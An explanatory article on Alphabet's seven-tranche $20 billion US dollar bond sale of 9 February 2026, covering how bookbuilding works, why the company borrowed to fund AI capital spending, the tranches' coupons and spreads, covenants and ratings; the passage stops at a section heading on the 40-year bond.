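# Alphabet's $20 billion dollar bond sale of February 2026 and its order book

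## How does a company borrow $20 billion in one day?

On Monday 9 February 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, sold $20 billion of bonds in US dollars, its largest dollar bond sale up to then. The sale had seven parts, with repayment dates from 2029 to 2066. Press reports that morning gave a target of about $15 billion. Investors' orders passed $100 billion at their peak, which the financial press took as a sign of how readily investors would lend for the data centres and chips behind artificial intelligence (AI).

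Alphabet and its buyers agreed on all of this within one New York working day, which is less unusual than it sounds. Companies raised $2.22 trillion in the US corporate bond market in 2025, more than nine times what they raised by selling shares, according to industry figures cited in *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026). Alphabet's sale was unusually large, but it followed the same fast routine as most of these sales, which bankers call bookbuilding.

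### The terms

A bond is a loan that investors can sell to one another. The borrower receives money now, pays interest every year and repays the bond's face value on a fixed date, called its maturity. The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of face value, and on Alphabet's dollar bonds it never changes. One of the seven bonds has a coupon of 4.8% and matures in 2036, according to *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet's law firm. An investor who holds $1,000 of this bond receives $48 a year and gets the $1,000 back in 2036.

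The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond to maturity, given the price paid. It equals the coupon when the price equals face value, and it rises as the price falls. For example, a bond with one year left to run, a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 4.8% will pay $1,048 in a year. A buyer who pays $1,000 for it earns 4.8%, while one who pays $990 earns about 5.9%.

Investors compare the yield on a company's bond with the yield on US government bonds, called Treasuries, which they treat as having almost no risk of default. The spread is the company's yield minus the yield on a Treasury of similar maturity. It compensates buyers mainly for the risk that the company won't repay and for the difficulty of selling a bond that fewer people trade. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so "T+95" means 0.95 percentage points above the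 Treasury yield. On $20 billion, one basis point is $2 million a year in interest.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. A rating of BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or higher counts as investment grade, and anything lower counts as high yield. Many insurers and funds have rules that restrict their holdings of high-yield debt. Alphabet is rated investment grade.

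A tranche is one part of a bond sale, with its own maturity, coupon and price. Borrowers split their sales because investors want different maturities. A life insurer with pensions to pay in 2060, for example, has little use for a three-year bond. In *Syndicate Structure, Primary Allocations, and Secondary Market Outcomes in Corporate Bond Offerings*, Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) studied 5,573 US corporate bonds from 2010 to 2018 and found that about 69% of the investment-grade bonds came from sales with more than one tranche.

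### Before the sale opens

A company that wants to offer bonds to the general public in the United States has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Registering from scratch takes time, so large, regular borrowers use a shelf registration, a general filing that lets them sell bonds whenever they choose by adding a supplement for each sale. Alphabet's current shelf registration dates from April 2025.

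A company can send out the supplement before the terms are set. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the draft for a sterling sale one day after the dollar sale, has blanks for the amounts, the coupons and most of the maturity dates. It also contains very little about how Alphabet's business was doing, and the company referred readers to its annual report for that information. It had filed the report on 5 February, two business days before the dollar sale.

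Bond sales also go faster when investors already know the borrower. A company's first sale of shares can take weeks or months, partly because investors have no market price to go by. Bond buyers usually have one, because only 4% of the investment-grade bonds that Bessembinder and colleagues studied were the borrower's first. Alphabet had sold $17.5 billion of dollar bonds and €6.5 billion of euro bonds in November 2025.

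The company also hires its banks in advance. The group of banks that sells a bond is called a syndicate. Its senior members, the bookrunners, deal with the borrower and collect the orders, while the co-managers have a smaller role. Cleary Gottlieb named six banks as representatives of the underwriters, meaning the lead banks: BofA Securities, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Deutsche Bank, RBC Capital Markets and Wells Fargo. In an investment-grade sale, the bookrunners normally get equal shares of the bonds and equal pay.

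The banks earn their pay through the underwriting discount. They buy the bonds from the borrower for slightly less than investors pay, and keep the difference. The borrower and the banks negotiate this percentage before the sale, so more orders do not raise it. The fee averaged 0.65% across the investment-grade bonds in Bessembinder and colleagues' sample. That rate would come to $130 million on $20 billion, but the typical bond in the sample, counting the high-yield ones, was for $500 million, so the average is a poor guide to what Alphabet paid.

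### From price talk to launch

On the morning of a sale, the banks invite orders and announce the initial price talk, which is the spread at which they first offer each tranche. Alphabet's banks had done this by 10:30 in New York (15:30 GMT) on 9 February, when Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Looks to Raise About $15 Billion From US Bond Sale* (2026) reported the news. It cited people with direct knowledge of the sale, who described as many as seven tranches and said the longest, due in 2066, would pay about 1.2 percentage points over Treasuries.

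Hotchkiss and colleagues explain that banks typically open with a spread well above the one they expect to end with, because a generous offer draws orders early and makes the sale unlikely to fall short. If orders exceed the bonds on offer, the banks can then lower the spread and see which investors keep their orders in.

Insurers, pension funds, asset managers and other institutions place their orders within hours. An investor may order through any bank in the syndicate, and some use several, so the banks merge their lists and remove duplicates to produce the order book. The pace can be hard on fund managers, who may need a credit committee's approval or have to ask colleagues in another time zone how much they want. *Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), a guide to European practice from the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, describes sales in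 which investors ordered billions within minutes. To give investors more time, many banks in Europe now keep the book open for at least an hour. ICMA cautions that American practice may differ in detail.

Once the book is large enough, the banks announce guidance with a lower spread than the initial talk. Some investors then drop out or cut their orders. A fund that wanted the 2066 bond at 120 basis points over Treasuries may not want it at 95, or may want half as much. ICMA asks investors to be clear with the banks about the spread or deal size at which they would reduce or cancel their orders. A borrower that mistakes inflated orders for real demand can push the spread too low, and the bonds can trade badly afterwards.

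The day's orders therefore usually have two different totals. The peak book is the largest total they reach, generally while the initial spread still applies. The final book is the total left after the banks announce the final spread. News reports often give only one of these, and the peak makes demand look stronger.

At launch, the banks fix the size and spread of every tranche. *PIPELINE* (2026), a running list of new bonds from the market-news service MNI, listed Alphabet's bonds as launched at 18:11 GMT, or 1:11 p.m. in New York. The total was now $20 billion, and the spread on the 2066 bond was 95 basis points, about 25 below the initial price talk. The entry came two hours and 41 minutes after the first Bloomberg Law story, though the book had probably opened a little before that story appeared. The same list shows that Thermo Fisher, which makes laboratory equipment, launched $3.8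 billion of bonds in four tranches that day.

Bankers call an increase like the one from $15 billion to $20 billion upsizing. Alphabet may well have been ready to borrow $20 billion from the start if the spread was right. The $15 billion figure came from unnamed people, not from Alphabet. Borrowers also tend to know beforehand how much they want, and ICMA thinks the size of the book seldom changes their minds by much. A book only slightly larger than the sale is enough to allow an increase.

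### Pricing, allocation and settlement

At launch nobody knows the exact yield, because Treasury yields move all day. The banks set it at pricing by adding the spread to the Treasury yield at an agreed moment. They then usually choose a round coupon just under that yield, and a price just under face value to make up the difference. The median investment-grade bond in Bessembinder and colleagues' sample sold at 99.79% of face value.

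The borrower and the banks then sign a contract. Under the terms of Alphabet's sterling sale, each bank agrees to buy a stated amount of the bonds and is responsible only for its own share. If the banks buy any of the bonds, they must buy all of them, subject to conditions such as their lawyers' approval. The banks formally buy the whole issue and resell it, but they already have investors' orders when they sign, so they take far less risk than the wording suggests.

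Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026) reported at 4:45 p.m. in New York (21:45 GMT) that the sale was complete, with one of the biggest order books of all time.

When investors order more bonds than are for sale in the United States, one bookrunner, the "bill and deliver" bank, decides how much each investor gets on behalf of the whole syndicate. The job rotates from sale to sale and brings no extra fee. The borrower sees the order book and can influence the allocations. Banks tend to favour investors who hold bonds for years over those with a record of flipping (selling at once for a quick gain). They may also count an order as smaller than stated if it looks inflated, for instance because it is far larger than the fund's previous orders or arrived late, after news of heavy demand had spread.

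Bessembinder and colleagues found that a median of only 91 investors received bonds in a sale, and that the median investment-grade allocation was $6.7 million. Alphabet's smallest tranche was three times the size of the typical bond in their data, so its allocations were probably larger or more numerous. The timing of Alphabet's sale on 9 February fits their sample, in which four fifths of investment-grade allocations took place between 1:00 and 4:30 in the afternoon.

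The banks also support the price if the bonds trade badly, and they prepare for this by allocating slightly more bonds than exist. If they allot $102 million of a $100 million bond, they owe investors the extra $2 million and have to buy it in the secondary market, where investors trade with one another after the sale. This buying supports the price, but it can cost the banks money because they normally have no right to buy the extra bonds from the borrower at the original price, as banks in a share sale often do. Bessembinder and colleagues found that syndicates over-allot mostly when demand looks weak, and that the median investment-grade bond was over-allotted by only 0.5%. With an order book as large as Alphabet's, the banks had little reason to over-allot by more than that.

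Trading in a new bond can begin on the day of the sale, but investors pay for it later. Cleary Gottlieb gave the closing date as Friday 13 February, four business days after the sale. On that day, investors would pay for and receive their bonds, and Alphabet would receive the proceeds. Secondary trades in the United States ordinarily settle after one business day, so anyone who resold the new bonds before Thursday 12 February had to agree on a later settlement date.

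On 10 February, Alphabet also sold £5.5 billion of sterling bonds, including £1 billion due in 100 years, and 3.055 billion Swiss francs of bonds (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances*, 2026). Each was the largest sale ever by a company in its market. Together with the dollar bonds, they brought the total to almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026).

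## Why did a company as profitable as Alphabet borrow?

Alphabet ended 2025 with $126.8 billion in cash and investments it could quickly sell, more than six times what it borrowed on 9 February 2026. It most likely borrowed because it planned to roughly double its capital expenditure in 2026, meaning its spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres, servers and chips. The business would probably not bring in enough cash to pay for that as well as dividends and share buybacks. This is a fairly strong inference, but Alphabet never gave it as the purpose of the bonds.

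### Finances at the end of 2025

Buyers could find most of the relevant figures in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company's annual report. The main ones, in billions of dollars, were:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 350.0 | 402.8 |
| Operating cash flow | 125.3 | 164.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Free cash flow | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| Share buybacks | 62.2 | 45.7 |
| Dividends | 7.4 | 10.0 |
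| Cash and marketable securities, year-end | 95.7 | 126.8 |
| Long-term debt, year-end | 10.9 | 46.5 |

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. A company can use it to buy back shares, pay dividends, buy other companies or repay debt.

These are better guides for a lender than profit. Alphabet's net income was $132.2 billion, but this included $24.1 billion of gains on shares in other companies. Alphabet still held most of those shares, and it couldn't use the gains on them to pay interest until it sold them.

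Alphabet's operating cash flow and capital expenditure each rose by $39 billion in 2025, so free cash flow hardly changed. Long-term debt more than quadrupled. Alphabet raised $37.3 billion from bonds and its cash and securities grew by $31 billion, so in effect it still held most of the borrowed money at the end of the year. It seems to have been borrowing ahead of its spending.

Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2025 may also be a slightly high starting point for estimating 2026. A US tax law of July 2025 let companies deduct some investment and research costs sooner. Alphabet also had $15.6 billion of fines and settlements that it had recorded as costs but not yet paid, up from $9.8 billion a year earlier.

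### The spending plan for 2026

On 4 February, five days before the sale, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi told investors to expect capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026 (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*). Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the plan exceeded the previous three years' spending combined. This is true of all but the bottom of the range, since Alphabet spent $176.2 billion in those years, according to its accounts. Alphabet raised the guidance later in 2026 and also sold shares in June.

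Ashkenazi said the money would pay for computing capacity for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and for Google's consumer services, its advertisers and its cloud customers. About 60% would go on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. Just over half of the computing power for machine learning would serve the cloud business, whose backlog of contracted work had more than doubled in a year to $240 billion. Chief executive Sundar Pichai expected Alphabet to remain short of capacity throughout 2026.

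If operating cash flow stayed at $164.7 billion, and Alphabet again spent $45.7 billion on buybacks and $10.0 billion on dividends, it would have $109 billion left for capital expenditure. That would pay for about 60% of the planned amount, leaving a shortfall of $66 billion to $76 billion.

This estimate is cautious because Alphabet's cash flow has been growing and the company can cut buybacks at any time. It had already cut them to $5.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, from an average of about $13 billion a quarter over the first three. The next table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions about cash flow and buybacks, in billions of dollars and with dividends unchanged.

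| Assumption for 2026 | Cash left for capital expenditure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow and buybacks as in 2025 | 109 | 66–76 |
| Buybacks at the pace of late 2025 | 133 | 42–52 |
| No buybacks | 155 | 20–30 |
| Cash flow grows 31%, as it did in 2025 | 161 | 14–24 |
| Cash flow grows 31%, buybacks at the pace of late 2025 | 184 | 0–1 |

Only the last and most favourable case closes the gap, and it leaves out several other large bills. Alphabet had agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud security company, for $32 billion in cash, and Intersect, which builds data centres and power plants for them, for $4.8 billion plus its debts. It was also providing most of a $16 billion investment in Waymo, its driverless taxi business. In 2025 it had paid $14.2 billion in connection with employees' share awards, a cost that recurs every year.

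Alphabet could still have managed without the bonds for a while. In the cautious case, its cash and securities would have covered the shortfall and the two acquisitions, which together come to between $103 billion and $113 billion. But that would have left it with perhaps $14 billion to $24 billion at the end of the year, before the other bills, and there was no sign that spending would fall in 2027.

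### How the pace of borrowing changed

Until 2025 Alphabet rarely sold bonds. At the end of 2024 it had only $12 billion of them outstanding, all from dollar sales in 2016 and 2020. Its dollar sales from 2020 until February 2026 were:

- **2020:** $10 billion, with maturities up to 2060. The bonds still outstanding at the end of 2025 have coupons between 0.8% and 2.25%.
- **April 2025:** $5 billion in four tranches, with maturities up to 2065 and coupons between 4% and 5.3%, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet $5 billion notes offering*. Davis Polk was the banks' law firm. Alphabet's accounts date the bonds to May.
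- **November 2025:** $17.5 billion in eight tranches, with maturities up to 2075 and fixed coupons between 3.875% and 5.7% (Davis Polk's *Alphabet $17.5 billion notes offering*).

The interval between dollar sales shrank from more than four years to about six months and then to three. With the February sale, Alphabet had borrowed $42.5 billion in dollars in less than a year. It also sold its first euro bonds in April 2025, as Reuters' *Google owner Alphabet to tap US dollar, euro bond markets* (2025) noted, and sold more in November.

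Coupons were far lower in 2020, when Alphabet borrowed half as much as it did on 9 February 2026, so cheap money alone is unlikely to explain the later sale. The main change since 2020 was that Alphabet wanted to spend more.

### Alphabet's reasons and other people's

Alphabet has said little about why it borrows. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the proceeds of the dollar sale were for "general corporate purposes", which could include repaying debt. That phrase covers almost any spending, and Alphabet had used the same one for all its 2025 bonds. Repaying debt can't explain much of the sale, because only $2 billion of Alphabet's bonds fell due in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027.

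In its annual report, Alphabet listed borrowing among the long-term trends in its business and wrote that it might seek more debt or other financing "to support our capital and operating needs". Capital needs include acquisitions as well as data centres.

On the earnings call, an analyst asked Ashkenazi whether Alphabet had a target for operating income or free cash flow when it decided how much to invest. She named no target, but said the company considers its cash flow and balance sheet and wants to invest "in a fiscally responsible way" that keeps its finances very healthy. Her answer is compatible with a policy of borrowing to preserve cash, although she was explaining the level of investment and did not mention bonds.

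Journalists linked the borrowing to AI much more directly. Business Recorder (2026) wrote that Alphabet was borrowing to fund its AI infrastructure and that big technology companies were relying less on their own cash flow. Bloomberg Law took the almost $32 billion that Alphabet raised in dollars, sterling and francs as a sign of the industry's enormous need for funds.

The arithmetic supports the view that Alphabet borrowed to pay for AI. If it had kept capital expenditure at the 2025 level, the same cash flow would have covered its dividends and buybacks with $17.5 billion to spare. But nobody can trace a bond's proceeds to a particular data centre, because the money goes into the same accounts as everything else. One could equally say that the bonds paid for Wiz, whose price was almost exactly the $32 billion raised, or that they allowed the buybacks to continue. It is safer to say that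 Alphabet would have had much less reason to borrow on this scale without its AI spending plan.

Alphabet hasn't explained why it did not use up its cash first, so the reasons are again inferences. The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026), about a later sale in August, argued that the company was choosing cheap debt over selling more shares or draining its cash, and was not under strain.

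Borrowing instead of spending its cash costs Alphabet fairly little. The company earned $4.3 billion of interest in 2025 on cash and securities that averaged roughly $111 billion, a return of about 3.9%. The fixed-rate dollar bonds it sold that November had an average coupon of 4.92%. At those rates, borrowing $20 billion while keeping the same amount invested costs about $200 million a year before tax, or less than 0.2% of Alphabet's operating income. The comparison is rough because the cash is mostly in short-term investments, while the bonds had an average maturity of about 20 years.

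The bond sale gives Alphabet money to use if revenue falls or bond investors become less willing to lend. Alphabet had reason to want this cash because at the end of 2025 it had $149.1 billion of purchase commitments and similar obligations, of which $113 billion were short-term, mostly orders for equipment. It also had $10 billion of unused bank credit lines and a programme to borrow up to $25 billion through commercial paper, but commercial paper usually has to be repaid within months. Long-term bonds spare Alphabet from having to renew such loans when borrowing conditions are poor.

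Companies also like to pay for long-lived assets with long-term debt, so that the assets are still earning money when the debt falls due. This reasoning fits Alphabet's buildings, which Ashkenazi said could last 40 years or longer. It fits the servers that make up 60% of the spending less well, since they will be obsolete long before a bond due in 2066 matures.

### The risks Alphabet disclosed

Unlike shareholders, bond buyers receive only their coupons and their money back even if AI makes Alphabet far richer, so they care mostly about what could go wrong with its spending plan. Shareholders worry about this too. Fortune (2026), reporting on the new guidance, wrote that investors punish technology companies when they doubt that the returns will justify the spending.

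Briefly's *Alphabet calls out new AI-related risks* pointed out at the time of the sale that the annual report contained new material for both groups. One risk was leasing. Alphabet builds most of its data centres itself, but it was also signing large leases with outside operators, which it warned could raise its costs and complicate its operations. It had committed to $58.5 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres. These leases start between 2026 and 2031, and most run for one to 25 years. The total was larger than Alphabet's long-term debt, though none of it was yet on the balance sheet.

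Alphabet also warned that it could end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy" if the industry went into a downturn, or if customers or suppliers failed to meet their large long-term contracts. Alphabet might then not receive the payments it was counting on, including those in its $240 billion cloud backlog, while still owing its own.

Some of the exposure comes from other companies' debts. Alphabet had promised to pay up to $16.9 billion if certain data-centre companies failed to meet their obligations, and up to $5.7 billion to support suppliers buying equipment for power projects. It may never have to pay most of this money.

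The threat to advertising is probably the most important for lenders, because advertising brought in more than 70% of revenue. Google Services, the division that includes search, YouTube and almost all the advertising, had an operating income of $139.4 billion, compared with $13.9 billion for Google Cloud. Losses elsewhere brought Alphabet's total below that of Google Services alone. Alphabet was spending most of its cash on AI, and it wrote that AI was quickly reshaping the advertising industry and that it could not be sure of adapting well. Bondholders were therefore relying on the profits of a business that AI might weaken.

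The latest results showed no such weakening. Revenue from search and related advertising grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, and Pichai said he had seen no evidence that people were using Google's Gemini chatbot in place of search. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so a warning in an annual report is not a forecast. The leases and purchase commitments, by contrast, are contracts Alphabet has already signed.

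Alphabet's bondholders have little power to restrain its borrowing or its payouts to shareholders. In the draft prospectus for its sterling bonds, Alphabet warned buyers that the contract does not limit further borrowing, restrict dividends or buybacks, or require a minimum level of cash flow. If Alphabet failed, the creditors of its subsidiaries, including some data-centre landlords, would have first claim on those subsidiaries' assets. The dollar bonds very probably have the same terms. Their buyers were relying on Alphabet's profits and its wish to keep a high credit rating.

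## What were the seven tranches, and what do they cost Alphabet?

The seven bonds cost Alphabet about $961 million of interest a year, an average coupon of 4.80%. The amounts and coupons in the table come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice it filed with the SEC when the sale closed on 13 February. The spreads, which the banks lowered during the day of the sale, come from MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026). The last column is the amount multiplied by the coupon.

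| Matures | Years | Amount ($bn) | Coupon | Spread | Interest a year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | 2.50 | 3.700% | T+27 | 92.5 |
| 2031 | 5 | 3.00 | 4.100% | T+43 | 123.0 |
| 2033 | 7 | 3.00 | 4.400% | T+53 | 132.0 |
| 2036 | 10 | 4.25 | 4.800% | T+63 | 204.0 |
| 2046 | 20 | 1.50 | 5.500% | T+75 | 82.5 |
| 2056 | 30 | 4.00 | 5.650% | T+83 | 226.0 |
| 2066 | 40 | 1.75 | 5.750% | T+95 | 100.6 |
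| Total or average | 15.3 | 20.00 | 4.80% | T+62 | 960.6 |

The averages are weighted by tranche size. Multiplying each tranche's amount in billions of dollars by its years to maturity gives 7.5 for the 2029 bond (2.5 times 3) and 70 for the 2066 bond (1.75 times 40). The seven results add up to 306, and dividing by 20 gives an average maturity of 15.3 years. The same method gives an average spread of 61.7 basis points. Alphabet (2026) reported the same average coupon and an average maturity of 15 years in its first-quarter accounts.

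### Interest and proceeds

The spread over US Treasuries accounts for only about $123 million of the yearly interest (61.7 basis points on $20 billion), or 13%. The other $837 million is roughly what the US government would have paid to borrow the same amounts for the same periods.

Buyers earn slightly more than the coupons because the bonds sold at a small discount to face value, and Alphabet's cost is higher still because it also pays the banks' fee. Alphabet put the effective interest rates on the seven bonds, which include both the discount and the fee, at between 3.93% and 5.84%. The lower figure must belong to the 2029 bond and the higher one almost certainly to the 2066 bond, so buyers' yields were between 3.70% and 3.93% on the 2029 bond and between 5.75% and 5.84% on the 2066 bond.

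After the discount and the fee, Alphabet received an estimated $19.85 billion for bonds with a face value of $20 billion. The estimate is based on the discounts and issuance costs that Alphabet had yet to charge against profit, which rose by $264 million in the first quarter, when it sold about $31.1 billion of bonds in three currencies. The dollar bonds' proportional share would be $170 million, but the true share is probably nearer $150 million, because banks charge more for selling longer bonds and the sterling bonds had twice the average maturity. Alphabet must still repay the full $20 billion, so its average cost is about 4.9% a year rather than 4.80%.

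Some of the interest reduces profit only later. When a company borrows while it is building something, accounting rules require it to add some of the interest to the asset's cost and charge it against profit gradually over the asset's life. In the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet added $265 million of interest to the cost of assets and reported $533 million as an ordinary expense, so about a third of its interest had not yet affected profit. At the end of March it had $108.6 billion of assets that were not yet in service.

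Alphabet can easily afford the interest payments, which come to about 0.6% of its 2025 operating cash flow. It earned more than four times as much in interest on its own cash and securities that year. If Alphabet leaves all seven tranches outstanding until maturity, it will pay about $16.3 billion of interest by 2066. Two thirds of that will be on the 30- and 40-year bonds, which raised only 29% of the money.

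### Why Alphabet split the sale

Selling several maturities let Alphabet borrow from different groups of investors on the same day. It would probably have had to offer a higher spread to sell all $20 billion as a single 15-year bond. Company treasurers, banks and short-term bond funds tend to buy three- and five-year bonds, whose prices move relatively little. General bond funds, including those that track an index, buy a large part of the seven- and ten-year bonds. Life insurers and pension funds tend to buy 30- and 40-year bonds. These are general habits, not a record of who bought Alphabet's bonds, which borrowers seldom publish.

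Splitting the sale also spreads out the repayments. A company that has to repay $20 billion on one day may need to borrow again when lenders are nervous. The largest repayment from this sale is $4.25 billion in 2036, which Alphabet could have paid from less than two weeks of its 2025 operating cash flow.

Alphabet could have lowered its annual interest bill by borrowing for only three years. At 3.70%, $20 billion would cost $740 million a year, $221 million less than it is paying, assuming investors would have bought that much three-year debt at that rate. In return for the extra cost, Alphabet has fixed its rate on most of the money for ten years or more. Whether that proves worthwhile depends on interest rates in the 2030s and later.

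### Why longer bonds have higher spreads

Lending for 40 years is riskier than lending for three. Investors can judge fairly easily whether Alphabet will be able to pay its debts in 2029. But in 2066 the company will be 68 years old, counting from Google's incorporation in 1998, and few technology companies have stayed dominant for that long.

The price of a long bond also falls further than that of a short one when investors demand a higher yield. If each bond were trading at face value and the yield investors demand rose by one percentage point, the 2029 bond would lose about $28 for every $1,000 of face value and the 2066 bond about $138. The 2029 bond would lose less because its holders will soon have their money back and can reinvest it at the higher rate. Investors who may have to sell before maturity will want to be paid for the risk of a larger loss.

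Spreads rose much faster with maturity at the short end. The spread widened by 16 basis points between the three-year and five-year bonds, or eight per extra year, but by only 12 between the 30-year and 40-year bonds, or just over one per extra year. Demand from insurers and pension funds probably helps keep the longest spreads down, since these investors have few other highly rated 40-year bonds to choose from. The US Treasury sells nothing longer than 30 years, so the banks measure both the 30-year and 40-year bonds against the 30-year Treasury.

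From the 2029 bond to the 2066 bond, the coupon rises by 2.05 percentage points. A wider spread over Treasuries accounts for 0.68 points of that, and higher Treasury yields at long maturities account for almost all of the rest.

### Forty-year debt and six-year servers

Alphabet's longest bonds will far outlast its servers. In 2023 Alphabet began spreading the cost of a server over six years in its accounts, up from four. If it replaced its servers every six years, it would do so about five times before repaying the 2056 bond and six times before repaying the 2066 one.

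Suppose Alphabet spent $1,000 from the 2066 bond on servers. It would pay $345 of interest over the six years it used them. Over the following 34 years it would pay another $1,955 of interest, while also having to pay for newer servers. It would then repay the $1,000.

The mismatch is much smaller across the whole sale. Alphabet has to repay $8.5 billion, or 43% of the total, within seven years, and 64% within ten. The 20-, 30- and 40-year bonds make up the remaining 36%. Servers and network equipment made up about 60% of what Alphabet calls its technical infrastructure, measured at cost. The other 40% or so was data-centre land, buildings and related assets, many of which last for decades. The mix of maturities is therefore fairly close to the mix of assets, though Alphabet has not said that this is why it chose them.

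Alphabet will pay its bondholders from the earnings of the whole company, not of particular servers, so an old server matters to them only if Alphabet's AI spending as a whole fails to produce enough income. If that happened, buyers of the 2029 bond would probably have been repaid before it did much harm, while buyers of the 2066 bond would still be owed their full principal.

### What the ratings mean

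Moody's rates Alphabet Aa2, its third-highest grade, and S&P rates it AA+, its second-highest. Moody's would have to lower its rating by eight steps, and S&P by nine, to class Alphabet as a high-yield borrower.

S&P rates both Alphabet and the US government AA+, but Alphabet pays a higher interest rate at every maturity. This is partly because Treasuries are far easier to sell quickly and are the standard collateral for short-term loans.

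Alphabet's very high rating saved it little on the day of the sale. According to MNI, Thermo Fisher, whose ratings are several steps lower, sold five-year bonds at T+47, seven-year bonds at T+62 and ten-year bonds at T+70. Alphabet's spreads on those maturities were only four to nine basis points lower. At 20 years both companies paid T+75. Investors may have wanted extra yield from Alphabet, since it was selling five times as much debt as Thermo Fisher and they expected it to borrow again.

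Alphabet warned in the draft prospectus for its sterling bonds that a rating measures its ability to pay its debts when due and may not reflect every risk of owning the bonds. For example, a rise in interest rates could greatly reduce the market value of a 40-year bond without any change in its rating.

### What bondholders could claim

The bonds are senior unsecured debt. "Unsecured" means Alphabet has pledged no particular assets, so holders can't seize a data centre if the company fails to pay. "Senior" means that in a bankruptcy, holders would be paid before shareholders and any subordinated creditors, and would rank equally with Alphabet's other senior unsecured creditors, including holders of its earlier bonds.

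Two groups could still be paid before the bondholders. The first is any lender to whom Alphabet had pledged assets, although the parent company itself had no such debt at the end of 2025. The second group, the subsidiaries' creditors, is more important because Alphabet runs most of its business through subsidiaries, above all Google, which does not guarantee the bonds. Ranking behind these creditors is called structural subordination.

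At the end of 2025 the subsidiaries had no long-term debt and only about $2.5 billion of finance leases, which accountants treat much like loans. They may soon owe much more. By the end of March 2026, the payments due on leases that had not yet begun had risen from $58.5 billion to $75.6 billion, and some of these leases will become finance leases. Given Alphabet's profits, this is still a remote concern.

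Under the terms of the 2029 bond, Alphabet can't reduce or postpone the interest or the repayment without the consent of every holder affected. It can change many other terms if the holders of a majority of the bond agree. If Alphabet defaults, the holders can become entitled to immediate repayment of the whole amount.

### Early repayment

Alphabet may repay any of the bonds early, but the terms make this unattractive as a way to profit from lower interest rates. If it repays the 2029 bond before 15 January 2029, one month before maturity, it must pay any interest owed plus the higher of the bond's face value and what the remaining payments are worth at the time. Alphabet must calculate that present value with an interest rate only five basis points above the Treasury yield. From 15 January, it can repay the bond at face value plus any interest owed.

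Suppose Alphabet wanted to repay the bond two years before that date, and Treasury yields had fallen to 2%. The remaining payments would be worth about $1,032 per $1,000 of face value, so Alphabet would have to pay that much. The extra $32 or so would compensate holders for the high coupons they would lose. If Treasury yields had risen instead, the remaining payments would be worth less than $1,000, but Alphabet would still have to pay the full $1,000.

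This arrangement, called a make-whole call, is usually generous to investors. Alphabet sold the 2029 bond at 27 basis points over Treasuries, so calculating the redemption price at only five over produces a figure above the bond's normal market price. Companies mainly use the call to retire a bond that is in the way of another plan, such as a merger. The other six bonds have their own redemption prices.

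### The missing covenant

A covenant is a promise in a bond contract about what the borrower will or will not do. Alphabet issued its dollar and sterling bonds under the same master contract from 2016, which does not limit borrowing or payouts. Investment-grade bonds often lack such limits. Alphabet's bonds also lack a change-of-control covenant, which is more unusual.

That covenant protects investors if somebody buys the company. A buyer might fund the purchase by loading the company with debt, which would make the existing bonds riskier and lower their price. A typical covenant lets investors sell their bonds back to the company at 101% of face value if a takeover causes the company to lose its investment-grade rating. Without one, Alphabet's bondholders would have to keep their bonds or sell them at the market price.

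Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence*, published on the day the sale closed, set out the case against this. Julia Khandoshko, chief executive of the broker Mind Money, predicted that other companies would try to copy the terms once a famous borrower had obtained them. She also thought that buyers in the secondary market would have fewer rules to rely on, so prices would swing more with interest rates and investors' mood.

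Anthony Canales, head of global research at Covenant Review, which analyses bond contracts, agreed that most investment-grade bonds include the covenant. But he said investors see little risk that they will need such protection from companies this large. Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, did not expect real covenant protection in the bonds of the big AI spenders, which benefit from flexible terms while they raise so much money. Alphabet did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

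The reply is convincing for Alphabet, because hardly anyone could afford to buy one of the most valuable companies in the world, let alone with borrowed money. The larger danger to its bondholders is that Alphabet itself will borrow far more, which a change-of-control covenant would not prevent. The face value of its long-term debt rose from $49.1 billion to $80.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

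Khandoshko's worry about imitation is harder to dismiss. Canales thought smaller and lower-rated technology companies could run into trouble if they tried to copy Alphabet's terms. But he also noted that Oracle's $25 billion sale a week earlier and Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025 had lacked the same covenant. Investors had therefore already given it up for Oracle, whose credit rating is far below Alphabet's and much closer to high yield.

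## How was the price set, and was it cheap?

Alphabet borrowed at low spreads, but they were higher than its credit rating would suggest. Disney, whose rating is several steps lower, sold five- and ten-year bonds the next day at lower spreads than Alphabet had paid. The spread on Alphabet's 40-year bond fell from about 120 basis points to 95 during the day of the sale, but this is weak evidence of a good price because the banks chose the starting point.

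### The 40-year bond, from T+120 to T+95

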